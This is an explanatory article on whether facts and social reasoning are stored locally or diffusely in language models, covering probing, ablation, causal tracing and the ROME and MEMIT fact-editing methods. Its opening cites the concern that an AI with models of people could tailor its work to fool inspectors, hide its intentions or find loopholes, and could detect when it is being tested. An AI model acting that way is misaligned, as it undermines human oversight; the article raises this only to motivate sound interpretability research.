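# Localized factual knowledge and distributed social reasoning in neural networks

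## What does it mean for knowledge to be localized or distributed in a neural network?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. These weights store whatever the model has learned, from the capital of France to the way a jealous sibling behaves. A conventional computer stores each item at an address, as Hinton (1986) noted in contrasting computers with human memory, and uses that address to find and delete the item. Nobody assigns addresses in a neural network, but some knowledge may still be stored in a small, identifiable part of it. Researchers call such knowledge localized, and call other knowledge distributed, though each term covers several claims, some of which can be true when others are false.

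Whether knowledge is localized or distributed matters most to someone who wants to remove it. Researchers have had some success at finding individual facts in language models and editing them in place. Suppose an engineer wants a system for a narrow technical domain, such as chip design, that has no working model of what its users believe or might overlook, or of its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. Could the engineer remove these kinds of understanding from a general model as cleanly as selected facts?

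In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave reasons for wanting an AI that does not model people. Their example is an AI that designs a city's transit network, which people then inspect. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is fair evidence that it is good. If the AI does model people, the design may look good because it was tailored to the inspectors, so their approval is no longer an independent check. They also worried about manipulation, since a good psychological model makes it much easier to hide one's intentions or find a loophole that people will miss. They did not think the case decisive, because it is hard to tell a machine what people want without referring to people, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. They advised deciding whether a system should model people at all while it is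 still being conceived. Another option is to remove the models from a network that already has them, but whether this is possible depends on how the network stores them.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

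The components that add to the stream are attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs, process each position separately, and their hidden elements are called neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a neuron by two sets of weights. The first determines which pattern in the stream activates the neuron, and the second determines what the neuron adds to the stream when active. This is why feed-forward layers are often described as memories, in which a cue matches a key and a value is returned. Some studies instead work with units, which are the coordinates of a layer's output vector.

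A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, so they differ from text to text. A fact the model has learned is always stored in the weights, but it is present in the activations only when something in the text triggers its recall.

Most of the tools work on activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones change the answer. Ablation disables chosen neurons, units or weights and measures what the model can no longer do. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component's activations may matter a great deal even when its own weights don't store the ability. The component may instead combine the outputs of other components.

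### Four senses of "localized"

People who call an ability localized may mean that they can read it from a single place in the network, that they can change it at a single place, that it depends on few parts, or that it depends on parts used for nothing else.

Reading a value with a probe is the weakest of these. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with a two-number example. Suppose the activations hold the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe learns to read the first copy. If that copy is deleted, the probe fails, but a new probe trained on the remaining (0, y) reads the second copy perfectly. The information is still present, and whether the model's answers suffer depends on which copy the later layers use.

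Real networks behaved like the example. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, deleted the direction that a probe had found, and fitted a new probe. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. To test whether a model needed the information, Jiang had to keep deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Probe accuracy was also a misleading guide to depth, since in every pretrained model the layer where the probe was most accurate was several blocks above the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

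Changing a model's behaviour by editing one place in it is better evidence of where knowledge is, because it involves the model's own output. The best-known editing methods rewrite a fact with a small "rank-one" change to a single layer, but edits elsewhere might also work. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compares attention heads selected by probes with heads picked at random, and finds the selected heads no better for steering what the model writes. They did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, so the result depended partly on the measure used. If edits in unrelated places work equally well, the site of a successful edit is weak evidence of where the knowledge is.

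The two remaining senses are directly relevant to removal. *Spread* is how many weights or neurons an ability depends on. *Sharing* is how far those same weights or neurons also serve other abilities. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts that Tim van Gelder drew this distinction in 1991. He separated representations that merely extend over many elements from superposed representations, in which the same elements carry several contents at once. Extension makes a representation resistant to damage, because losing one of many elements does little harm. Superposition comes in degrees, and van Gelder thought it the better meaning for "distributed".

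There is good reason to expect features to share neurons. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. One neuron may therefore become active for several unrelated concepts.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two separate skills, each of which was to compute whether certain input bits add up to an odd or an even number. They then removed neurons while trying to keep only one skill. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could while leaving the wanted skill recoverable, some of the unwanted skill was often recoverable too. How entangled the two skills were varied a good deal with the random seed used for training.

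They also pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, down to what it needed for Python code. After some retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that had scored lowest for Python. This evidence is only suggestive, because they used a simple greedy pruning method, as they acknowledge, and because retraining can hide the difference between a good choice of neurons to delete and a bad one.

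### Measuring a clean removal

To compare abilities one needs a number. Delete the parts on which a target ability seems to depend, measure how far accuracy falls on the target and on other abilities, and divide:

selectivity = on-target drop ÷ mean off-target drop

A selectivity of 1 means the deletion harms the target no more than it harms everything else. The table below gives an invented example in which a four-option test measures each of a model's several abilities, and the model scores 65 on every test. Guessing scores 25, so a drop of 40 points means the ability is gone.

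| Invented ability | Depends on | Neurons deleted | On-target drop | Mean off-target drop | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 private neurons | all 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| B | 10 shared neurons | all 10 | 40 | 30 | 1.3 |
| C | 3,000 private neurons | 10 of them | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| C | 3,000 private neurons | all 3,000 | 40 | 1 | 40 |

A and B have the same spread, yet removing B nearly ruins the model. C has 300 times the spread of A, so it will seem impossible to remove to a researcher who deletes ten neurons at a time. Once someone has found all 3,000 neurons, though, C can be removed as cleanly as A. Sharing limits clean removal more than spread does. Spread makes the search longer and makes a test with a fixed number of deletions misleading, but it doesn't cause removal to damage the rest of the model.

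Research on multilingual models uses similar measures to identify which neurons serve which language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the performance drop in the target language with the mean drop in the others. On Belebele, a reading test on which guessing scores 25, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47. Overwriting the chosen neurons with their average activations from other languages removed 22% of the target language's margin above chance, or about five points, and lowered no other language's score by more than 2.4 points. The damage was selective, but most of the ability remained. A ratio of the two drops leaves out how much ability was lost, so a selectivity score should be reported with the size of the drop in the target language.

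Averages can also hide severe damage to one ability when many others are unaffected. *CRANE* (2026), another study of language neurons, guards against this by comparing the damage to the target language with the damage to the worst-affected other language. It also distinguishes selectivity from exclusivity, since neurons may matter more to one language while still mattering to others.

Neuropsychologists long took a selective loss as evidence that an ability has its own parts. If one patient's injury impairs the first of two tasks but spares the second, and another patient's injury does the reverse, each task presumably depends on its own part of the brain. In 1994 Martha Farah described distributed networks that produced such selective deficits when damaged, which seemed to undermine this inference. In a 2005 reply, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, worked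 out what each of its 16 hidden elements did, and disabled them one at a time. The more local an element's role, the larger and more specific the loss, so perhaps Farah's networks were less distributed than their design suggested. LibreTexts supports the reply. The inference is still a reasonable presumption, and it is stronger when someone has also examined what the deleted parts do.

### Why facts and social reasoning might differ

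One hypothesis is that facts are easier to remove from a network than social reasoning because they are stored in fewer parts of it, or in parts that fewer other abilities use. Facts are numerous and largely separate, and each is rarely needed. A model can process millions of pages without needing the birthplace of a minor composer, and an error about it affects almost nothing else. But people wrote most of the text that the model learns to predict, so reasoning about people may help it predict much of that text.

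*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains what this implies. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention from them, and writes accordingly. The model sees only the words, which come from many writers with different beliefs and desires. As a text goes on, the words so far limit what its writer can believe and want, and good prediction uses those limits. In fiction, the words also depend on what the characters believe and want. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the last pages of a detective novel, where guessing the next word may require deduction to narrow the list of suspects, physical reasoning about the path of a bullet, and social reasoning about motive, all at once. If training calls on social reasoning this often, and together with so many other kinds of reasoning, it may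 have built social reasoning into weights that serve everything else, which would make it resemble ability B.

The argument has a weak step, because constant use does not imply sharing. Every sentence uses grammar, but that alone does not show that grammar and arithmetic use the same neurons. A rarely used fact might also share its neurons with many others, because facts that seldom come up together seldom interfere. Michaud and colleagues raise a more basic uncertainty at the end of their study. A model's generality may come from a great many task-specific circuits, in which case one could in principle keep some and discard the rest. Or it may come from a single unified algorithm, in which case a narrow model as strong as a general one could be hard to make.

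Social reasoning might instead form a module, as it appears to in the human brain. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) scanned 21 adults while they read short stories about people's beliefs, or about photographs and maps that no longer matched reality. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel.) An earlier study had found that a brain region active during the belief stories also helped redirect attention. Scanning at finer resolution, Scholz and colleagues found that the peaks of activity for belief stories and for redirecting attention were 6 to 10 millimetres apart. In the eleven people who showed both activations, the overlap averaged 3% of the active volume.

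Brain injury is the human counterpart of an ablation. Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, describe two patients whose shared damage lay almost entirely in the corresponding region on the left side. Both failed to take another person's belief into account unless someone explicitly asked them what that person thought or would do. The loss was distinctive but partial, because they lost only the unprompted use of the ability.

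Brains can save energy by keeping most neurons quiet on any given task. That doesn't explain why a language model would develop a similar pattern, because nothing in its training penalizes active neurons. Han and colleagues, who report finding human-like modules in language models, suggest that the reason is interference. Computations that run at the same time over the same text can corrupt one another if they use the same neurons, and learning in one domain can overwrite what the network has learned in another. Using separate neurons protects against both problems. The detective novel example can therefore support either side, because the more often social reasoning has to run alongside other kinds, the more useful it is to keep it separate.

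The brain evidence doesn't fit neatly with the word "module". When people answer questions about mental states rather than factual ones, *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* finds activity in a network that includes both temporo-parietal junctions, the temporal poles and parts of the medial frontal and parietal cortex. This looks more like ability C than ability A, with many parts and perhaps little sharing. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* reports that different tasks produce different patterns, and cites the argument that "theory of mind" is one name for several processes.

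Factual knowledge has no single location in the brain either. It belongs to what psychologists call semantic memory, which is general knowledge of objects, words, facts and people. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* reports general agreement that this memory involves a widely distributed network, and disagreement only about whether the network has a central hub. Taken at face value, the analogy with the brain suggests the reverse of the hypothesis: social reasoning would have its own parts of the network, and facts would be hard to localize.

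## How do researchers find a stored fact and rewrite it?

Early work on transformers suggested that individual facts can be located within them. Researchers first looked in the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put the idea that these layers work as memories into a formula. For a stream vector x, the layer's output is (leaving out a constant)

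output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ, the key and value of neuron i, are its incoming and outgoing weights, and f is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the output.

The researchers tested this description on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the fragments often just ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. Up to 3.5% of the values in the upper layers also gave the highest score to the word that came next in the neuron's top fragment, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

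This memory combines the output of many neurons rather than keeping one item in each slot. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes these layers as memories, and compares their neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations down into more readable features.

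Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts. They gave BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They kept only the high-scoring neurons that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact, because neurons that respond to grammar or wording should no longer score high when the wording changes.

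About four neurons per fact remained, out of nearly 37,000. That number is partly a choice, since the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital city and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons, while two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 on average.

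Dai and colleagues also tried to change what the model knew by rewriting the values of a fact's neurons. The model then gave the chosen new answer for 34% of facts, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. In another test, they erased whole relations by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing places of birth doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) on that relation and raised it by only 1% on others. Erasing places of work raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and 10% on others. The damage was selective, but removing a fact's four neurons had left most of the probability of a correct answer intact, so something else in the network also contributed to it.

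### Causal tracing

The neuron scores depend on small changes to one activation at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a cruder intervention, called causal tracing, to study the whole network. They damaged the model's information about the subject of a sentence, then looked for the activations that could repair it.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on it in three ways:

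1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back, at one token and one layer. Everything downstream of it then runs as usual.

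They repeat the restored run for every token and layer. If restoring one activation brings back "Seattle" while the rest of the subject's information is still scrambled, that activation must have carried the information needed for that answer.

Two quantities summarize the result. Write P for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\* for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(h) for its probability when activation h has been restored. Then

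total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the right answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that loss restoring h recovers. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the probability of the right answer fell from about 27% to about 8.5%, and Meng and colleagues give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The largest indirect effect away from the end of the prompt was 8.7 points, from restoring the residual stream at layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name. Activations near the output, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, as expected, because the answer has to appear there.

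The stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so this result alone doesn't show which components were responsible. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

These two figures come from restoring the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at a time. Meng and colleagues used bands because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, which they took as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers. The 6.6-point figure is for a band centred on layer 17 that covers about a fifth of the model's depth.

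A further test supported the role of the feed-forward layers. When the researchers restored an early state but froze the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, the early state no longer brought the answer back. Freezing attention in the same way had no such effect. Some facts did not follow the average pattern. For example, the model identified the maker of "Windows Media Player" from the word "Windows", and the end of the name hardly mattered.

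### Writing a new fact into one layer

Causal tracing works on activations, but a lasting edit has to change the weights. Meng and colleagues supposed that any middle layer could store any fact, and tested this by writing false facts into a single layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

ROME edits W, the matrix of outgoing weights from all the neurons in a layer, and treats W by itself as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of all those neurons' activations for a subject, and the value is the vector that W outputs for that key. ROME therefore associates a fact with a pattern across all the layer's neurons, whereas Dai and colleagues had attributed it to a handful of them.

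Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The new key, k\*, is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random openings. To find the new value, v\*, researchers keep the weights fixed and optimize an output vector so that the model answers "Paris" when that vector replaces the layer's normal output. They also penalize changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle as a building.

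It remains to change W so that it returns v\* for k\*. Put the keys already stored in the columns of a matrix K, and their values in the columns of V. If training has made W the best fit to these pairs, in the sense of least squared error, then

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (a vector, in this case) changes the condition to

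Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtract one equation from the other, write C for KKᵀ, and solve:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is a single column times a single row. The formula needs only C, not a list of the keys that training stored, which nobody has. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output changes by

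(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is the full change made for the Space Needle, multiplied by a number that measures how much k overlaps with k\*. If they don't overlap, the number is zero and the edit doesn't affect the other subject. The matrix C⁻¹ gives little weight to directions that many stored keys use, which shifts the edit towards directions that few use.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, so the output for every key is the key itself. Nine stored subjects have the key (1, 0) and one has the key (0, 1), which makes C a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), and we want to change its output from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Then C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9, and Λ = (0, 2) ÷ 10/9 = (0, 1.8). The edited matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 2.8). The last column of the table shows an edit that ignores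 C and treats all directions alike.

| Key | Output before | Output after ROME | Output if the edit ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), Space Needle | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), nine subjects | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), one subject | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2) |

Both edits install the new fact. ROME moves the nine common subjects by only 0.2 each but gives the rare one a larger error, and the total squared error is 3.6 instead of 10. With only two dimensions, the new key has to overlap with some other key. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so a direction that other subjects hardly use is much easier to find.

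Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, and used it to score edits on three measures. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Generalization is the same measure on rephrased prompts. Specificity is how often the model still gives the right answer a higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect, such as other buildings in Seattle. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalization and 75.4% for specificity, compared with a specificity of 78.1% for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME's efficacy but cut specificity to 40.4%. The knowledge-neuron method hardly worked on this model, with an efficacy of 28.7% against 22.2% for no edit.

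The edits also affected the model's free writing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change another physicist's field. But an edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the model in effect stores these as two facts.

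ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, the same location that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there. However, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best place to edit a fact is often different from the one causal tracing identifies.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME makes one edit at a time, and the damage from these edits accumulates. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and found that the model began to degrade by the 32nd edit. Their method, MEMIT, differs from ROME in two ways.

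One is that it inserts many facts in a single calculation. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, which is to store new pairs while preserving old ones. ROME insists that the new pair be exact, while MEMIT accepts a small error on every new pair. With the new keys in a matrix K₁, and with R for the gap between the wanted values and the current outputs, the change to the weights is

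Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ plays the part that C has in ROME, scaled by a setting that decides how much the old memories count.

MEMIT also differs by spreading each fact over several layers. Causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT calculates what the residual stream should contain after layer 8, then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method recomputes the activations after each step because an edit to one layer changes the next layer's input.

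After 10,000 edits from CounterFact, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalization and 73.7% for specificity. ROME scored about 50% on all three, no better than chance. Specificity was 83.5% before the edits, so even MEMIT damaged some neighbouring facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) examines this damage by applying MEMIT to one fact after another. Neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily as the edits accumulated, and the model also lost some of the earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME. The facts in these layers are separate enough to allow many individual edits, but they share weights.

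These results are better evidence of where a fact can be written than of where it was originally stored. MEMIT adds a correction to the stream that outweighs the original answer, which would work even if the original fact was stored outside the six layers it edits. Someone who wants to remove a fact also needs to know how the model recalls it.

### Recall takes several steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J when the models recall a fact. One of their prompts was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". They found that recall takes three steps.

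While the model processes the subject's name, the early feed-forward layers add many kinds of related information to the stream at the name's last token. When the researchers translated the stream at that token into words, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. That share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off ten early feed-forward layers, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention.

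Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject's enriched vector. The researchers showed this order by preventing the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, and blocking the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

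The last step selects the correct attribute, which until then ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector. For 68.2% of prompts, some attention layer wrote the answer to the last token as its top word, and feed-forward layers did this for 31.3%. In about a third of these extractions, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, such links were spread over 150 heads, and those with the most encoded hundreds each. Part of a fact can therefore be stored in an attention head that also holds parts of many other facts.

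Later studies have identified more routes. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the current view as one in which the contributions of several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. For example, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that for facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, a date in the prompt affects the answer both by changing what the model assembles at the subject's last token and by acting directly at the end of the prompt. The model uses both routes for most questions.

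The pattern also varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models relied on early feed-forward layers, as before, but in Qwen-based models the early attention layers mattered more. The results also depended on the intervention. When Choe and colleagues froze those attention layers in their corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done, they saw little effect. The importance of attention reappeared only when they blocked its output altogether.

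The most direct evidence against a single location comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name and replaced the activations at the others with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the replaced layers. They kept removing layers this way until they couldn't remove any more without losing the answer.

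For most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, that set contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one other sufficient set, usually longer and deeper in the network than the one the model normally uses. A fact therefore needs several layers to work together, and it may also have a backup if they fail. The backup is the greater obstacle to removal, because breaking one necessary step disables a path but leaves any separate path intact.

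### Finding facts in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each feed-forward layer consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Experts are convenient to study because researchers can easily record the router's choices and switch an expert off.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used a common failing in which a model answers an obscure question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Experts that are more active when the answer is right probably help to recall the fact. This comparison needs no artificial noise, because the translations produce both correct and incorrect answers.

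The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of which has 128 experts per layer and sends every token to eight of them. They asked each question in between 12 and 42 languages. To avoid picking experts with a general role, they left out the first and last layers, excluded experts that were prominent across many questions, and subtracted each language's average routing. They then selected up to 25 experts per question that were significantly more active in the languages in which the model had answered correctly. They switched all of these off and asked the question again.

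| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Average number selected per question | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost, selected experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost, experts selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

In GLM-4.5-Air, switching off the selected experts destroyed 43 percentage points more of the correct answers than switching off random experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the difference was 31 points. Experts selected for a different question did little more harm than random experts, so the method was finding parts specific to each fact. When other questions serve as the off-target tests, selectivity is about 6.6 for GLM-4.5-Air and 4.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But this measure compares facts only with other facts, so it doesn't show how the deletions affected reasoning.

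Twenty experts are also a much larger target than four neurons. In GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, they make up about 0.35% of the experts and contain more than 300 million weights. The experts selected for a fact were scattered across the layers, and most were selected for that fact alone. Bandarkar and colleagues caution that an expert may be needed for recall without storing the fact. Indeed, when they steered the model towards the selected experts in languages where it had failed, its answers did not improve.

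The deletion rarely removed a fact completely. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for 18% of the questions, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 12%. Some answers changed from wrong to right after the deletion. Bandarkar and colleagues think the model sometimes reaches an answer by another route when its usual one is blocked, which would also explain why many of the facts survived.

The method needs failures to compare with successes, so it applies only to facts that a model knows unreliably. Even among these facts, deletion worked markedly less well when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The facts that a model knows best, which the method can't test, may have the most backups.

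## Does finding a fact show where to change it?

Meng and colleagues averaged their causal tracing results over many facts, picked layers near the peak, and found that edits there worked. If those layers matter because they store the facts, tracing and editing should also agree for each fact. For example, a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6 than a fact that traces to layer 18. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found no such agreement.

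They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. For each fact they measured two quantities at nine different layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when the clean outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers replace the noisy ones. The rewrite score measures how far ROME raises the probability of a new, false answer:

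rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

A score of 1 means the model has become certain of the new answer.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, sometimes in the first three layers and sometimes in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that traced more strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite score each factor explains.

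| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edits | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other kinds of edit, where there was much more variation. It held when edits were scored on paraphrased prompts or on damage to neighbouring facts, and also for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and a localization method that replaces activations with zeros.

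### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four more tasks. One of their prompts was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain".

- Tracing reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
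- Fact amplification raises it.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

They carried out each task with ROME, with MEMIT, and by fine-tuning either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success. The tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2%.

Tracing was most useful for fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it explained about 3% more of the variance, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere. This effect is statistically significant, and Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy input, which only fact forcing shares with tracing. Even for fact forcing, an engineer would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

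Fact erasure is the important case for removal, and knowing where a fact had been traced to gave almost no help in suppressing it. The task only requires the model to stop giving the answer, so success doesn't show that the fact has been erased.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit doesn't have to be where the original fact is. For example, if layers 5 and 18 both contribute to the answer "Seattle", an edit to layer 12 could still change that answer, even though layer 12 had no part in it.

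| Contribution to the final score | Seattle | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 12, edited | 0 | 8 |
| Layer 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

The model now answers "Paris", and the edit would have worked equally well at layer 3 or layer 20. The edit overrides the original fact without deleting it. The weights that produce "Seattle" are unchanged, and the model will answer "Seattle" again if the edit is undone or weakened enough.

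Hase and colleagues propose that this kind of override explains their results, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still find it surprising that the position of an edit matters so little, because layers respond to what they read from the stream, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model recalls it, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the model's output. The success or failure of an edit therefore neither confirms nor refutes a tracing result.

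Even so, much of Meng and colleagues' work still holds. The feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name take part in recall, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with those that tracing picked out, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them. But a successful edit at a layer does not show that the fact is stored there.

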